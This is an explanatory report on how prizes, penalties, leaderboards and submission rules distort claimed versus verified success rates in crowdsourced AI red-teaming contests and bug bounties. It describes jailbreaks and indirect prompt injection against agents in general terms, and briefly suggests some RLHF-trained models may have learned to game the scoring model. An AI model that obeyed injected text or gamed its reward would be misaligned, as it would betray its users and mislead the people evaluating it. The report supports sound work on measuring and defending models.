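# How competitive incentives distort self-reported success in crowdsourced AI red teaming

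## What crowdsourced red teaming reports as success

Red teaming means attacking a plan or system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reports that the US military used the term as early as the 1960s for modelling Soviet behaviour. Computer security adopted it long before anyone applied it to chatbots. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an AI model to produce something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that replaces the instructions a model should be following with the attacker's. In the indirect form, the attacker hides that text in a web page, email or forum post, where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will come across it while working for somebody else.

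Companies and public bodies now hold contests in which crowds red team AI systems. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened its online Arena in September 2024. Its largest contest, in October 2026, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Governments also take part, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore.

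Organisers give several reasons for crowdsourcing red teaming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that a fixed set of test attacks becomes less useful as models improve, whereas people adapt to the defence they face. Microsoft wanted better defences and wider awareness of prompt injection attacks, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) argued that no single organisation could test models across the world's languages and cultures in its report on a 2024 contest on cultural bias, the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

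Most of these contests pay for successes, but they count successes in different ways. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a 2025 contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and three AI companies, offered $171,800 in prizes. Its rules allocated $86,000 to leaderboards for the number of successful "breaks", $45,000 to pools that paid the same sum for every break, and $25,800 to bounties for the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a weekly batch. A behaviour is one specific forbidden thing that the organiser asks participants to make the model do. The rest rewarded newcomers and people who found models refusing harmless requests. The ten participants with the most breaks were also eligible for a fast-tracked job interview.

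Other contests measured success differently. Singapore's 2024 contest awarded one to three points for each successful exploit, with more for those that took fewer prompts, and gave teams bonuses for covering several kinds of bias. The 2025 ATLAS Challenge ranked teams by attack success rate, and a language model judged which attacks had worked (*Pushing the Limits of Safety*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all five of its biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and kept its discretion to pay smaller amounts for partial successes (OpenAI, 2026).

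### Rating, submitting and arguing

Whatever the prize, someone has to claim that an attack worked, and the attacker usually does so first. Contests and studies collect this claim in three forms, which give participants very different amounts of discretion.

The simplest measure of success is the attacker's own rating. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic's models behave badly in conversation. After each conversation, the worker rated how well the attack had gone, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, so each worker decided both what counted as bad and whether the model had done it. Some workers asked for instructions on making bombs or drugs, and the researchers were not sure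 that these workers knew enough chemistry to evaluate the answers. One strength of the method is that workers rate every conversation, including the failures.

When a contest judges submissions, participants don't decide which attempts succeeded, but they still choose which ones to submit. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, change the attack and try again without any judging. Automated judges ruled only on the attempts that participants chose to submit. In Singapore's 2024 contest, participants similarly flagged responses they thought were biased and gave their reasons, and trained human annotators accepted or rejected each submission.

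Written reports give participants the most discretion, because they choose the flaw, select the evidence and argue for how much the flaw matters. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes Generative Red Team 2, an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference whose organisers challenged the audience to find flaws in an open language model called OLMo. They wanted to see whether the customs of software bug reporting would carry over to AI. A panel of judges evaluated the reports, and one of the two submission routes allowed participants to run tests automatically, according to the winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. The evidence in a report might be one transcript or a pattern across hundreds of runs, so it is hard to tell how many attempts a report represents. Careful judges may also accept every fact in a report and still disagree about the flaw's severity.

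Organisers can remove nearly all of this discretion. In Singapore's second contest, held in January 2026, they hid a short string of text inside each test application, and participants scored by extracting the string and submitting it. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) explains that every participant had a different string, so nobody could gain by copying. A program can check such answers without any judgement. The format suits leaks of secret data, but it can't test whether a reply is prejudiced or a piece of advice is dangerous, because in those cases there is no string to find.

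### The terms, and an example

An *attempt* is one interaction in which a participant attacks a model. A *claim* is an attempt that the participant rates as successful or submits for judging. When participants rate their own success on a scale, the number of claims depends on the cut-off. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, counted a rating of 3 or more as a success when they needed a yes-or-no measure. A *verified success* is an attempt that someone other than the participant, or a separate check, has found to meet the written success rule. The *attack success rate* is the number of successes, either claimed or verified, divided by the number of attempts.

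A *false claim* is a claim that fails verification, whether the participant lied, was careless, or read the rule differently. *Inflation* is the amount by which the claimed rate exceeds the verified rate over the same attempts.

Suppose that participants make 10,000 attempts and claim 1,500 successes, a claimed success rate of 15%. The true rate could be lower or higher. If 1,000 attempts worked and participants claimed all of them along with 500 failures, the true rate is 10%. If 2,000 worked and participants claimed only 1,500 of them, with no false claims, the true rate is 20%. An organiser who sees only the claims cannot tell which of these, if either, happened.

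The stories differ in the grader's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. The grader can be a participant, a program or an expert. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the grader labels as successes, and specificity is the share of true failures labeled as failures.

| | If 1,000 attempts worked | If 2,000 attempts worked |
|---|---|---|
| True successes claimed | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| True failures claimed | 500 | 0 |
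| Sensitivity of the claims | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 1,500 / 2,000 = 75% |
| Specificity of the claims | 8,500 / 9,000 = 94% | 8,000 / 8,000 = 100% |
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |

In that column, one claim of success in three is false despite a specificity of 94%. Failures outnumber successes nine to one, so even the 6% of failures reported as successes add up to a large share of the claims. This will usually happen in contests against well-defended models, where failures far outnumber successes.

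Participants can under-report successes, as in the right-hand column, even when a contest pays for them. Gray Swan's 2025 rules gave no extra leaderboard points for breaking the same model on the same behaviour twice, which left little reason to submit the second break. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, settled ties in favour of the participant with the higher share of successful submissions, so contestants who cared about ties had a reason to hold back doubtful attempts. Some participants will also fail to recognise their own successes. If judges see only submitted attempts but the organiser divides by all attempts, the published rate counts every unsubmitted success as a failure.

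### One contest, several rates

Even with the verdicts fixed, the success rate depends on which counts the organiser uses as the numerator and denominator. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe recorded 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 verified successes, after they removed repeats of the same attack on the same model and behaviour. At least five percentages can be calculated from these totals and the counts for individual models.

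| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (submissions) | All attempts | 24.9% |
| Verified successes | All attempts | 3.2% |
| Verified successes | Claims | 12.8% |
| Behaviours on which Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once | Behaviours tried on it | 35.1% |
| Models that failed at least once | Models attacked | 100% |

All five are correct. The paper calculates attack success rate for each model as verified successes divided by all attempts, which is 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who saw only the 35.1% would form a very different picture of the same model. In the first row's contest, submitting meant asking for a ruling, so participants could submit an attempt they doubted without believing it had worked.

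Readers can miss a change in the unit used to calculate a success rate. Participants in the 2025 contest for the UK institute made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that contest, also reports an average attack success rate of 12.7%. It defines this rate as successes divided by user sessions. If a session can include several attempts, that would explain at least part of the gap.

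Some contests instead report the share of players who succeed. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) found that about 98% of active players in a ten-day contest solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. Only 217 of the 504 people who registered were active, so the 98% would fall to roughly 42% if all registrants were counted. The share of players who eventually succeed is also a poor measure of how often a single attack works, because a player may fail many times before succeeding once.

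### What depends on the rate

The most visible use of success rates is to compare models. CAISI holds that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt. In the contest it helped to analyse, the verified rate ran from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. But the choice of measure can change the finding. Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear trend with model size in the workers' own ratings, but when they scored the same conversations with a model trained to recognise harmful replies, one family of models, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, became harder to attack as size increased. Timing also matters. The organisers of the 2025 contest warned that OpenAI's late entry, o3, might have had an inflated rate because it joined late. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models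 by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably, rather than by success rate.

Developers also use red teaming before they release a model. Kahn reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have Gray Swan stress-test their models at that stage, and several models in the 2025 contest were still unreleased. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their measures for adversarial testing. An inflated success rate could delay a sound model or send engineers after weaknesses that do not exist, while an understated rate could lead a developer to release a weak one. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement across the field on how to assess red teaming. They list questions to settle before an exercise begins, including what counts as success and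 what incentives the participants have.

The least visible use of these results is as data for training and testing models. Ganguli and colleagues showed their workers two replies at every turn and asked which was more harmful. They used those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used that model to make assistants safer. Dziemian and colleagues gave attack data to the participating developers and built a benchmark, a standard test for later models, from 2,679 successful attacks. A false success in such data can teach a model to refuse something harmless, or can add an attack that never worked to a benchmark. The organisers of the 2025 contest ran its submissions through a stricter automated judge before selecting 4,700 attacks for their own benchmark.

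## How prizes and submission rules change what participants claim

Every claimed success rate depends on which promising attempts participants choose to claim. Hackers make the same choice in bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Most of the evidence comes from bug bounties because researchers have studied their incentives for longer than those in contests against AI models.

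### When a claim pays

Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability *q* that the judge will uphold a claim. An upheld claim earns a prize *b*. Making the claim costs *c* in time and effort whatever the ruling, and a rejected claim costs a further penalty *f*. A participant who cares only about money will claim when the expected prize exceeds the expected cost:

*qb* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success at which a claim is worth making:

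*q* > (*c* + *f*) / (*b* + *f*)

With a $50 prize, $1 of effort and no penalty, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The participant therefore gains on average by submitting an attempt even when they expect a 97% chance that the judge will reject it. A $5 penalty for rejection raises the threshold to 6/55, or about 11%.

The penalty also deters participants from claiming some real successes. Suppose participants estimate their chances correctly, the judge makes no mistakes, and the doubtful attempts are spread evenly between the two thresholds. Of every 1,000 claims the penalty deters, about 935 would have been false and about 65 true. The penalty therefore raises the specificity of the claims but lowers their sensitivity.

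Here *q* is the chance that the judge will agree, which may differ from the chance that the attack worked. Even a small error rate in the judge can matter a great deal when rejected claims carry no penalty. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures, a participant who knows that an attempt failed still has a 5% chance of winning $50, which is worth $2.50 for $1 of effort. If the participant can do this with 1,000 known failures, the expected profit is $1,500. With a $5 penalty for each rejected claim, each of those claims would lose $3.25 on average.

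Penalties only work if participants can't escape them. LWN reports that the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. A banned user therefore loses at most the value of the old account. AI tools have also reduced *c*, because a person can now produce a plausible report without understanding the flaw it describes.

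The formula describes a purely self-interested participant, but in experiments on cheating, many people pass up profitable lies. The threshold is therefore better read as a guide to the direction in which a rule pushes claims than as a forecast of how many will be false.

### Why participants skip the checking

So far *q* has been fixed, but participants can learn more about a doubtful success before they submit it, for example by running the attack again or comparing the model's answer with the written rule. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models how much of this checking hackers will do.

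In their model, a hacker spends time *t* looking for flaws and time *v* validating what turns up. The search produces *D*(*t*) potential flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. Validation settles the status of *I*(*v*) of them, starting with the easiest. Both activities have diminishing returns. The hacker throws away the findings that validation has shown to be false and reports everything else, including all the findings that nobody has checked. This gives:

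- valid reports = Φ*D*(*t*)
- invalid reports = (1 − Φ)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*))

The organisation pays a bounty *b* for each valid report, and the hacker values an hour of time at *W*. The hacker's payoff is therefore:

*b*Φ*D*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Validation time *v* only lowers the hacker's payoff. Validation adds no valid reports, because without it the hacker would still submit the real flaws, along with the false ones. The hacker therefore does best to spend no time on validation, however large the bounty is. A larger bounty makes hackers search for longer, which increases valid and invalid reports in the same proportion.

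The organisation bears the cost of this. It gains a value *V* from each valid report, less the bounty, and spends *C* on processing every report, valid or not. Laszka and colleagues compared three policies for bringing the two sides' interests closer together:

- An accuracy threshold admits only hackers whose reports are valid at least a given share of the time.
- A report-rate limit caps the number of reports that each hacker can submit in a period.
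- A "validation reward", despite its name, takes the form of a deduction from the hacker's earnings for each invalid report. It plays the same role as *f* in the claim formula.

They illustrated the policies with a group of hackers who validate fairly quickly and have one real finding in five. They set *V* at 10, *C* at 1 and the bounty at 2.07, the best bounty for the organisation when it has no other policy. The paper gives the organisation's gains from each policy but not the number of valid reports lost. Solving the model with the paper's functions gives those numbers, which are scaled here so that hackers submit 100 valid reports when there is no policy.

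| Policy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Organisation's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | – |
| Accuracy of at least 74% | 76 | 27 | 70% |
| Report-rate limit, at its best setting | 66 | 4 | 55% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 71 | 0 | 69% |

Every policy removes nearly all the invalid reports, but also between a quarter and a third of the valid ones, because validating each finding takes extra work and hackers therefore search less. The organisation still benefits overall in this example because it no longer processes 400 worthless reports.

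A rate limit is harder to set well than an accuracy threshold. The organisation's gain falls quickly if the rate limit is slightly too strict or too loose, and a badly chosen limit can leave the organisation worse off than having no policy. With an accuracy threshold, the gain barely declines if the organisation sets it above the best level. A deduction of about a twelfth of the bounty is enough to make these hackers validate everything.

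Laszka and colleagues then added a second group of hackers who were slower at validating. The largest possible gain was 52% with the deduction, 31% with the accuracy threshold and 13% with the rate limit. With a deduction, each hacker validates until the time for another check is worth more than the deduction it would avoid, so fast validators check more than slow ones. A single accuracy threshold makes slow validators spend too long on checking or leave. When the bounty was low, none of the policies helped, and strict ones could drive hackers away.

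These percentages depend on functions that the researchers chose for illustration. In the model, hackers also submit every finding they haven't disproved. Real people facing a large penalty might instead discard doubtful findings without checking them, which would lose more valid reports than the table suggests.

### What happened when platforms changed the rules

Laszka and colleagues cite a figure from Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty platform, that 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid. At HackerOne, another such platform, the share was 54% before the company began to tackle the problem in 2015. HackerOne then let its clients set accuracy requirements and rate limits, and said the share had dropped to around 25%.

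These are the platforms' own figures, and "invalid" covers spam and reports outside a programme's scope as well as reports of flaws that don't exist. HackerOne introduced both measures together, so its figures don't isolate the effect of either. A lower invalid share also doesn't show how many valid reports the rules kept out.

A submission limit can keep out a valuable report. Apple now caps the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day cooling-off period for those who reach the cap, according to 9to5Mac. *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (MacRumors, 2026) says the restriction stopped Bynario, a security start-up, from reporting a flaw that might give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, and had sent Apple five reports in 2026 when it hit the restriction. Apple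 has since contacted the company, and researchers can ask for a higher cap.

A cap works like a submission fee, because every report uses a slot the researcher could have saved for another. Fees and caps apply to both true and false claims. In the earlier example, charging everyone $5 to submit would produce a threshold of 12%, close to the 11% from a $5 penalty. But a participant whose success is certain would keep $44 of the $50 prize, compared with $49 under the penalty. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal to make testers pay the cost of processing their reports. They say that no programme has adopted it because it would deter too many hackers.

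Apple also has a penalty aimed more directly at false claims. Its bounty guidelines allow it to stop processing reports for 180 days from anyone who repeatedly submits ineligible ones, and to permanently remove a researcher after more than two such pauses. A paused researcher can still get a report through by capturing a "Target Flag", a token that Apple builds into its software as proof of a break-in. This exception limits the loss of valid reports, because Apple can confirm the flag without trusting the submitter.

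Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty from 1 October 2026, after a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze also shuts out valid reports of those flaws, although Google directs researchers to some of its other programmes.

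The maintainers of curl ended their bounty at the start of 2026, also because of a flood of bad reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the junk reports had since stopped. He wrote that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The end of the prizes may not explain the improvement, because developers of many other open-source projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Almost all reports now involve AI, and better AI tools may have raised the quality of reports everywhere.

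### How each response to incentives shifts the rate

Prizes and rules can lead participants to make false claims, and they also affect where participants aim their attacks, how often they repeat them and when they submit them. Some of these effects distort the reported success rate even when the judge rules correctly on every claim.

Participants can interpret borderline cases in their own favour. A model might refuse a request and then supply half of the forbidden information, or give instructions too vague to follow. If the threshold for submitting is a 2% chance of success, a participant who thinks there is a 30% chance that the judge will accept such a case has good reason to claim it. These claims raise the claimed success rate, and also the verified rate if the judge gives participants the benefit of the doubt. When the prize depends on severity, people have a similar reason to exaggerate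 how bad a flaw is. LWN's article on the curl bounty includes the remark that "every report is labeled critical". Exaggerating carries no penalty if a judge who disagrees simply lowers the rating.

Careless claims also raise the claimed rate, but competent verification removes them. They can come from people who believe what they are submitting. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, and one admitted to sometimes forgetting to read a programme's full scope and submitting flaws that it excluded. The organiser still has to process such reports. Carelessness becomes more common as submitting becomes easier relative to checking.

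Near-duplicates are harder to deal with because they are real successes. Suppose a participant makes 100 attempts and finds one attack that works, then rewords it 20 times and succeeds each time. The log now shows 21 successes in 120 attempts, a rate of 17.5%, but the participant found only one weakness. If the contest pays for each version, near-duplicates raise both the claimed and the verified rate, so comparing the two won't reveal the inflation. Refusing to pay for duplicates, as Gray Swan's 2025 leaderboards and many bug bounties do, reduces claims. Akgul and colleagues found that unpaid duplicates also frustrated bug bounty hunters.

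Participants also respond by choosing easy targets. Suppose attacks work 1% of the time against one model and 10% of the time against another. If participants divide their attempts equally, the overall success rate is 5.5%. If they make 90% of their attempts against the weaker model, it is 9.1%, even though neither model has changed and all the successes may be genuine. Choosing easy targets therefore raises both overall rates. Publishing a separate rate for each model avoids this error, but the stronger model's rate will rest on fewer attempts. A single model's rate can also rise in this way if participants concentrate on the easiest behaviours.

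Bug hunters seem to move towards easier targets. Of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed, twelve preferred newer programmes and six preferred older ones. Hunters generally expected newer programmes to have more bugs left. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in the records of 35 public programmes on HackerOne. In its simplest regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

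Maillart and colleagues also estimated that, within one programme, each doubling in the number of bugs a hacker found cut the expected payoff by about 27%. Rewards rose with further finds, but the chance of getting that far fell faster. Across all programmes together, they estimated that each doubling raised the expected payoff by about 14%, so moving to another programme made financial sense.

Finally, participants may withhold successes, which lowers both rates for as long as those successes go uncounted. One reason is that a later report may earn more. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the security researcher Andy Ozment for a bounty that starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a bug. The rising bounty is meant to reward difficult searches, but it also rewards waiting. Suppose the bounty starts at $50 and rises by $5 a day, and there is a 5% chance each day that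 a rival will report the same bug. On the first day, waiting gains $5 and risks 5% of $50, or $2.50. Waiting remains worthwhile until the bounty reaches $100 on day 10, when the daily gain equals the expected daily loss.

Participants may also withhold findings to keep them secret. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that people could reuse publicly reported bugs on other programmes. One said that once a report was public, everyone tried to score with the same issue elsewhere. In an AI contest, a participant whose attack works on several models may likewise hold it back if submitting it would show rivals the method or let the developer fix the weakness before the participant has used it everywhere. Two hunters also said they might not report a potential bug if they expected a dispute over whether it was in scope.

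Apple's guidelines reduce one incentive to delay reporting. An attack on a phone may need several flaws in sequence, and a complete chain earns more than its parts. Researchers can submit part of a chain for a reward immediately, then submit the full chain for reassessment if Apple hasn't yet released the relevant fix. An AI contest that gives its largest prize for breaking a model on every behaviour could similarly pay for individual successes as they arrive.

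### What different scoring systems encourage

Scoring systems affect claims by changing *b*, the value of one more upheld claim. The simplest system pays a fixed sum for every success, so the hundredth is worth as much as the first. The claim threshold is therefore the same for everyone throughout the contest, which makes behaviour relatively easy to predict. The main risks are that participants submit near-duplicates and pick easy targets. If the organiser instead divides a fixed pool of money among all successes, *b* falls as successes accumulate, and each false claim that gets past the judge takes money from everyone else.

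Paying only for the first success turns the contest into a race. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper on bug bounties, models such a race between a company's own staff and outside hackers. Each competitor's chance of finding the flaw first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's and on how hard the flaw is to find. In the model, more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company, and a more effective policy against duplicates can leave the company worse off. One plausible reason is that charging hackers for duplicates makes joining less worthwhile. But the model assumes that submitting a flaw costs nothing and leaves out false reports, so it can't show how many a race would produce.

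A race for a prize raises the claimed rate at first, because it encourages participants to submit before they are sure. Suppose a participant finds something that has a 50% chance of winning a $5,000 prize. An hour of checking would settle the question, but there is a 2% chance that a rival will claim the prize during that hour. The delay therefore costs $50 on average (2% of 50% of $5,000). Checking also saves the participant from the penalty in the half of cases where the claim is false. Even if the participant's time is free, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $100. Once somebody has won, the race lowers the claimed rate, because the other participants have no reason to report the same success.

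Apple pays for the first "complete and actionable" report it receives, even if someone else sent an incomplete one earlier. This reduces the pressure to rush, because an early claim with weak evidence doesn't secure the reward. A contest could similarly count a submission as first only when it includes everything the judge needs to reproduce the attack.

A speed score, which gives more points for succeeding quickly or in fewer prompts, also discourages checking and can distort the recorded number of attempts. Under a rule like the one in Singapore's 2024 contest, participants benefit from practising where the organiser isn't counting, such as on the public version of the same model. Someone who fails 50 times in private and then uses a working attack in the contest will appear to have succeeded on the first try. Their success rate is 100% in the contest's log but about 2% over all 51 attempts.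 This raises both the claimed and the verified rate, and judging the successful attack more carefully won't correct it. Time pressure can also have its own effect. Three of the bug hunters told Akgul and colleagues that time-limited events made the work feel more competitive.

When a contest ranks participants, the value of claiming another success depends on their current rank. Tournament theory, which the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen developed in the early 1980s to study pay based on relative performance, explains why. The value of one more success is the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning it, and that increase is largest for people close to a cut-off.

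Suppose that the top ten participants each win $1,000 and nobody else wins anything. For someone in eleventh place, one more success might raise the chance of a prize by 30 percentage points, which is worth $300. If submitting a claim takes $1 of effort and false claims carry no penalty, it is worth submitting any claim with more than about a 0.3% chance of counting as a success. For someone in 200th place, one more success might raise the chance of a prize by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth 50 cents, so even a certain success isn't worth the effort of claiming. The same contest can therefore produce many false claims from people near the cut-off and unreported successes from people far below it, and the overall reported success rate could be too high or too low.

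Rank also affects how much risk participants will take. Suppose someone is three successes behind tenth place with an hour left, and has time either to submit one certain success or to make ten claims that each have a 10% chance of being true. Both options yield one success on average. If the contest paid for each success, the certain one would be better because it takes less effort. But one success can't close a gap of three, so the participant does better with the ten doubtful claims, which have about a 7% chance of producing at least three successes. On average, nine of the ten will be false. A participant with a comfortable lead has little reason to make doubtful claims, especially if the contest breaks ties by accuracy.

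How strongly participants respond to a leaderboard depends on what a high rank brings them. In a survey of 159 bug hunters, Akgul and colleagues found that money was the most important of ten benefits and reputation the second least important. People may understate how much they care about status, but the result suggests that a leaderboard distorts participants' claims more when a high rank can bring cash or a job interview, as it could on Gray Swan's in 2025.

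Organisers can reduce the pressure at a cut-off by replacing one large step in the reward with many small ones, so that moving up a place never changes the reward by much. They can also look for signs of the problem by recording when each claim arrives and the participant's rank at that time. If a cut-off is encouraging false claims, the share of claims that the judge rejects should rise more among participants near the cut-off than among those far above or below it as the deadline approaches.

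## How many claimed successes were upheld in past contests

Several contests and studies have published enough figures to compare the successes participants claimed with those someone else confirmed. The confirmed share ranges from about one in eight claims to five in six. Much of that variation comes from differences in what counted as a claim and who checked it.

### Self-ratings without a prize

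The crowdworkers in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues were not competing for a prize. Most found the work through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. Another 17 came through the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Together they made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. The models they attacked are long out of date, but the study is still useful because the researchers had other people rate some of the same attacks.

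Flat pay gives workers a reason to hurry but not to exaggerate their success. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, which the researchers attributed to the pay, since people who finished more tasks earned more. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the 35% largely reflects how a small group judged its own work.

For the check, the researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random, 500 on each of two models. Three reviewers rated every one on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the attackers had used. The researchers then measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

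κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of ratings on the same item that match, averaged over all items. *P*ₑ is the share that would match if raters assigned ratings at random in the same overall proportions, and it equals the sum of the squares of those proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose several people each give a yes-or-no verdict on every attack, and 35% of all verdicts are "yes". Two people's verdicts on the same attack would match by chance 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of the time. If 76.8% of these pairs match, kappa is (0.768 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.49.

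Ganguli and colleagues found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. This measure counts a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 4, so a finer scale tends to lower it. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or more) and failure, kappa rose to 0.49. When they also left out the attacker, it rose to 0.55. The attackers' verdicts differed from the reviewers' slightly more than the reviewers' differed from one another. Kappa can't show whether the attackers were more generous or stricter, so it doesn't give the share of claims that the reviewers upheld.

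The level of agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of how many claims would fail through honest disagreement alone. If every rater calls the same share *p* of attacks successful, the chance that a second rater agrees with a verdict of success is *p* + κ(1 − *p*). With *p* at 35% and kappa at 0.49, that is 67%. A second rater would then reject about one in three self-rated successes, even if attackers were no more generous than other raters. A contest with an equally loose rule and a single judge per claim could expect a similar share of claims to fail, even if its prizes had no effect.

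The study's finding about model size also depended on the grader. Across models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), the workers' ratings showed no clear trend. The harmlessness model's scores, based on each conversation's worst reply, improved with size for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Neither measure is clearly the right one. Those models had been trained by reinforcement learning to score well with the same kind of scoring model, so some of the improvement was built in, and the larger models may simply have learned to get better scores. The workers' ratings avoid that problem, but each worker applied a personal standard. By both measures, the hardest models to attack were the ones that drafted 16 replies and offered the worker only the two least harmful.

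### Claims that went to human judges

The Generative Red Team Challenge at the 2023 DEF CON conference offered a graphics card worth $4,500 to each of the top three scorers. Participants had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, such as making a model miscalculate or reveal a hidden credit card number, and seven judges scored their submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, define a submission as a conversation that a participant sends for grading once they believe they have succeeded. The 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, and the judges accepted 2,702 of those submissions, or about 42%.

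Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42.3%, but the organisers printed 45.39% without an explanation. They may have left out about 430 submissions that nobody had graded yet, since the slides present "initial data" and 2,702 is 45.39% of about 5,953. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* mistakenly gave 2,702 as the number of submissions rather than the number accepted. If each conversation counts as an attempt, participants claimed success in 36.5% of attempts and the judges confirmed it in 15.5%, an inflation of 21 percentage points.

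The winners did much better than the average.

| Participant | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Second place | 21 | 19 | 90.5% |
| Third place | 27 | 18 | 66.7% |
| Everyone else | 6,312 | 2,644 | 41.9% |

This shows that nobody needed to make many doubtful claims to win, although the winners submitted far more than the average of about three per person. The third-placed participant won a card despite nine rejections. The results don't prove that careful claiming wins contests, because people reached the top by having submissions accepted.

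Acceptance also varied by task. ITPro Today reports that judges upheld 76% of submissions about faulty maths, 61% about invented geography and 45% about legal misinformation. Participants can check a sum before they submit it, whereas finding out whether a law exists takes research, so some of the difference may reflect how sure people could be of their claims. The models may also have been worse at maths. According to the organisers' later report (summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024), some of the eight models had little safety training while others had extra layers of protection, so the overall rate doesn't describe any one of them.

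The judges' verdicts were open to doubt. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers describes a rehearsal at Howard University with about one grader for every five participants. The organisers concluded that one person could do a first sort, but that final grades needed more than one. The organiser could not grade several submissions because grading them required a cultural background the organiser lacked. At DEF CON itself, seven judges would have had about 900 submissions each if one judge graded each submission, and twice that if two did.

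Annotators accepted a larger share of claims in Singapore's 2024 contest on cultural bias. At the in-person event, which had prizes for teams and individuals, participants flagged 2,209 responses and annotators accepted 1,335 (60.4%). In the online round that followed, 308 participants flagged 3,104 responses and annotators accepted 1,887 (60.8%).

The in-person figure combines two quite different rates. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the claims in English and accepted 49.2% of them. Each country had its own annotator for claims in the regional languages, and these annotators accepted 67.2%. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), every national delegation consisted of five red teamers and the annotator, so the person who ruled on a team's regional-language claims belonged to the delegation that stood to win the team prize. The opposite conflict can arise when a developer's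 own staff rule on claims against its model, as they did at DEF CON in 2024, according to *To Err is AI*.

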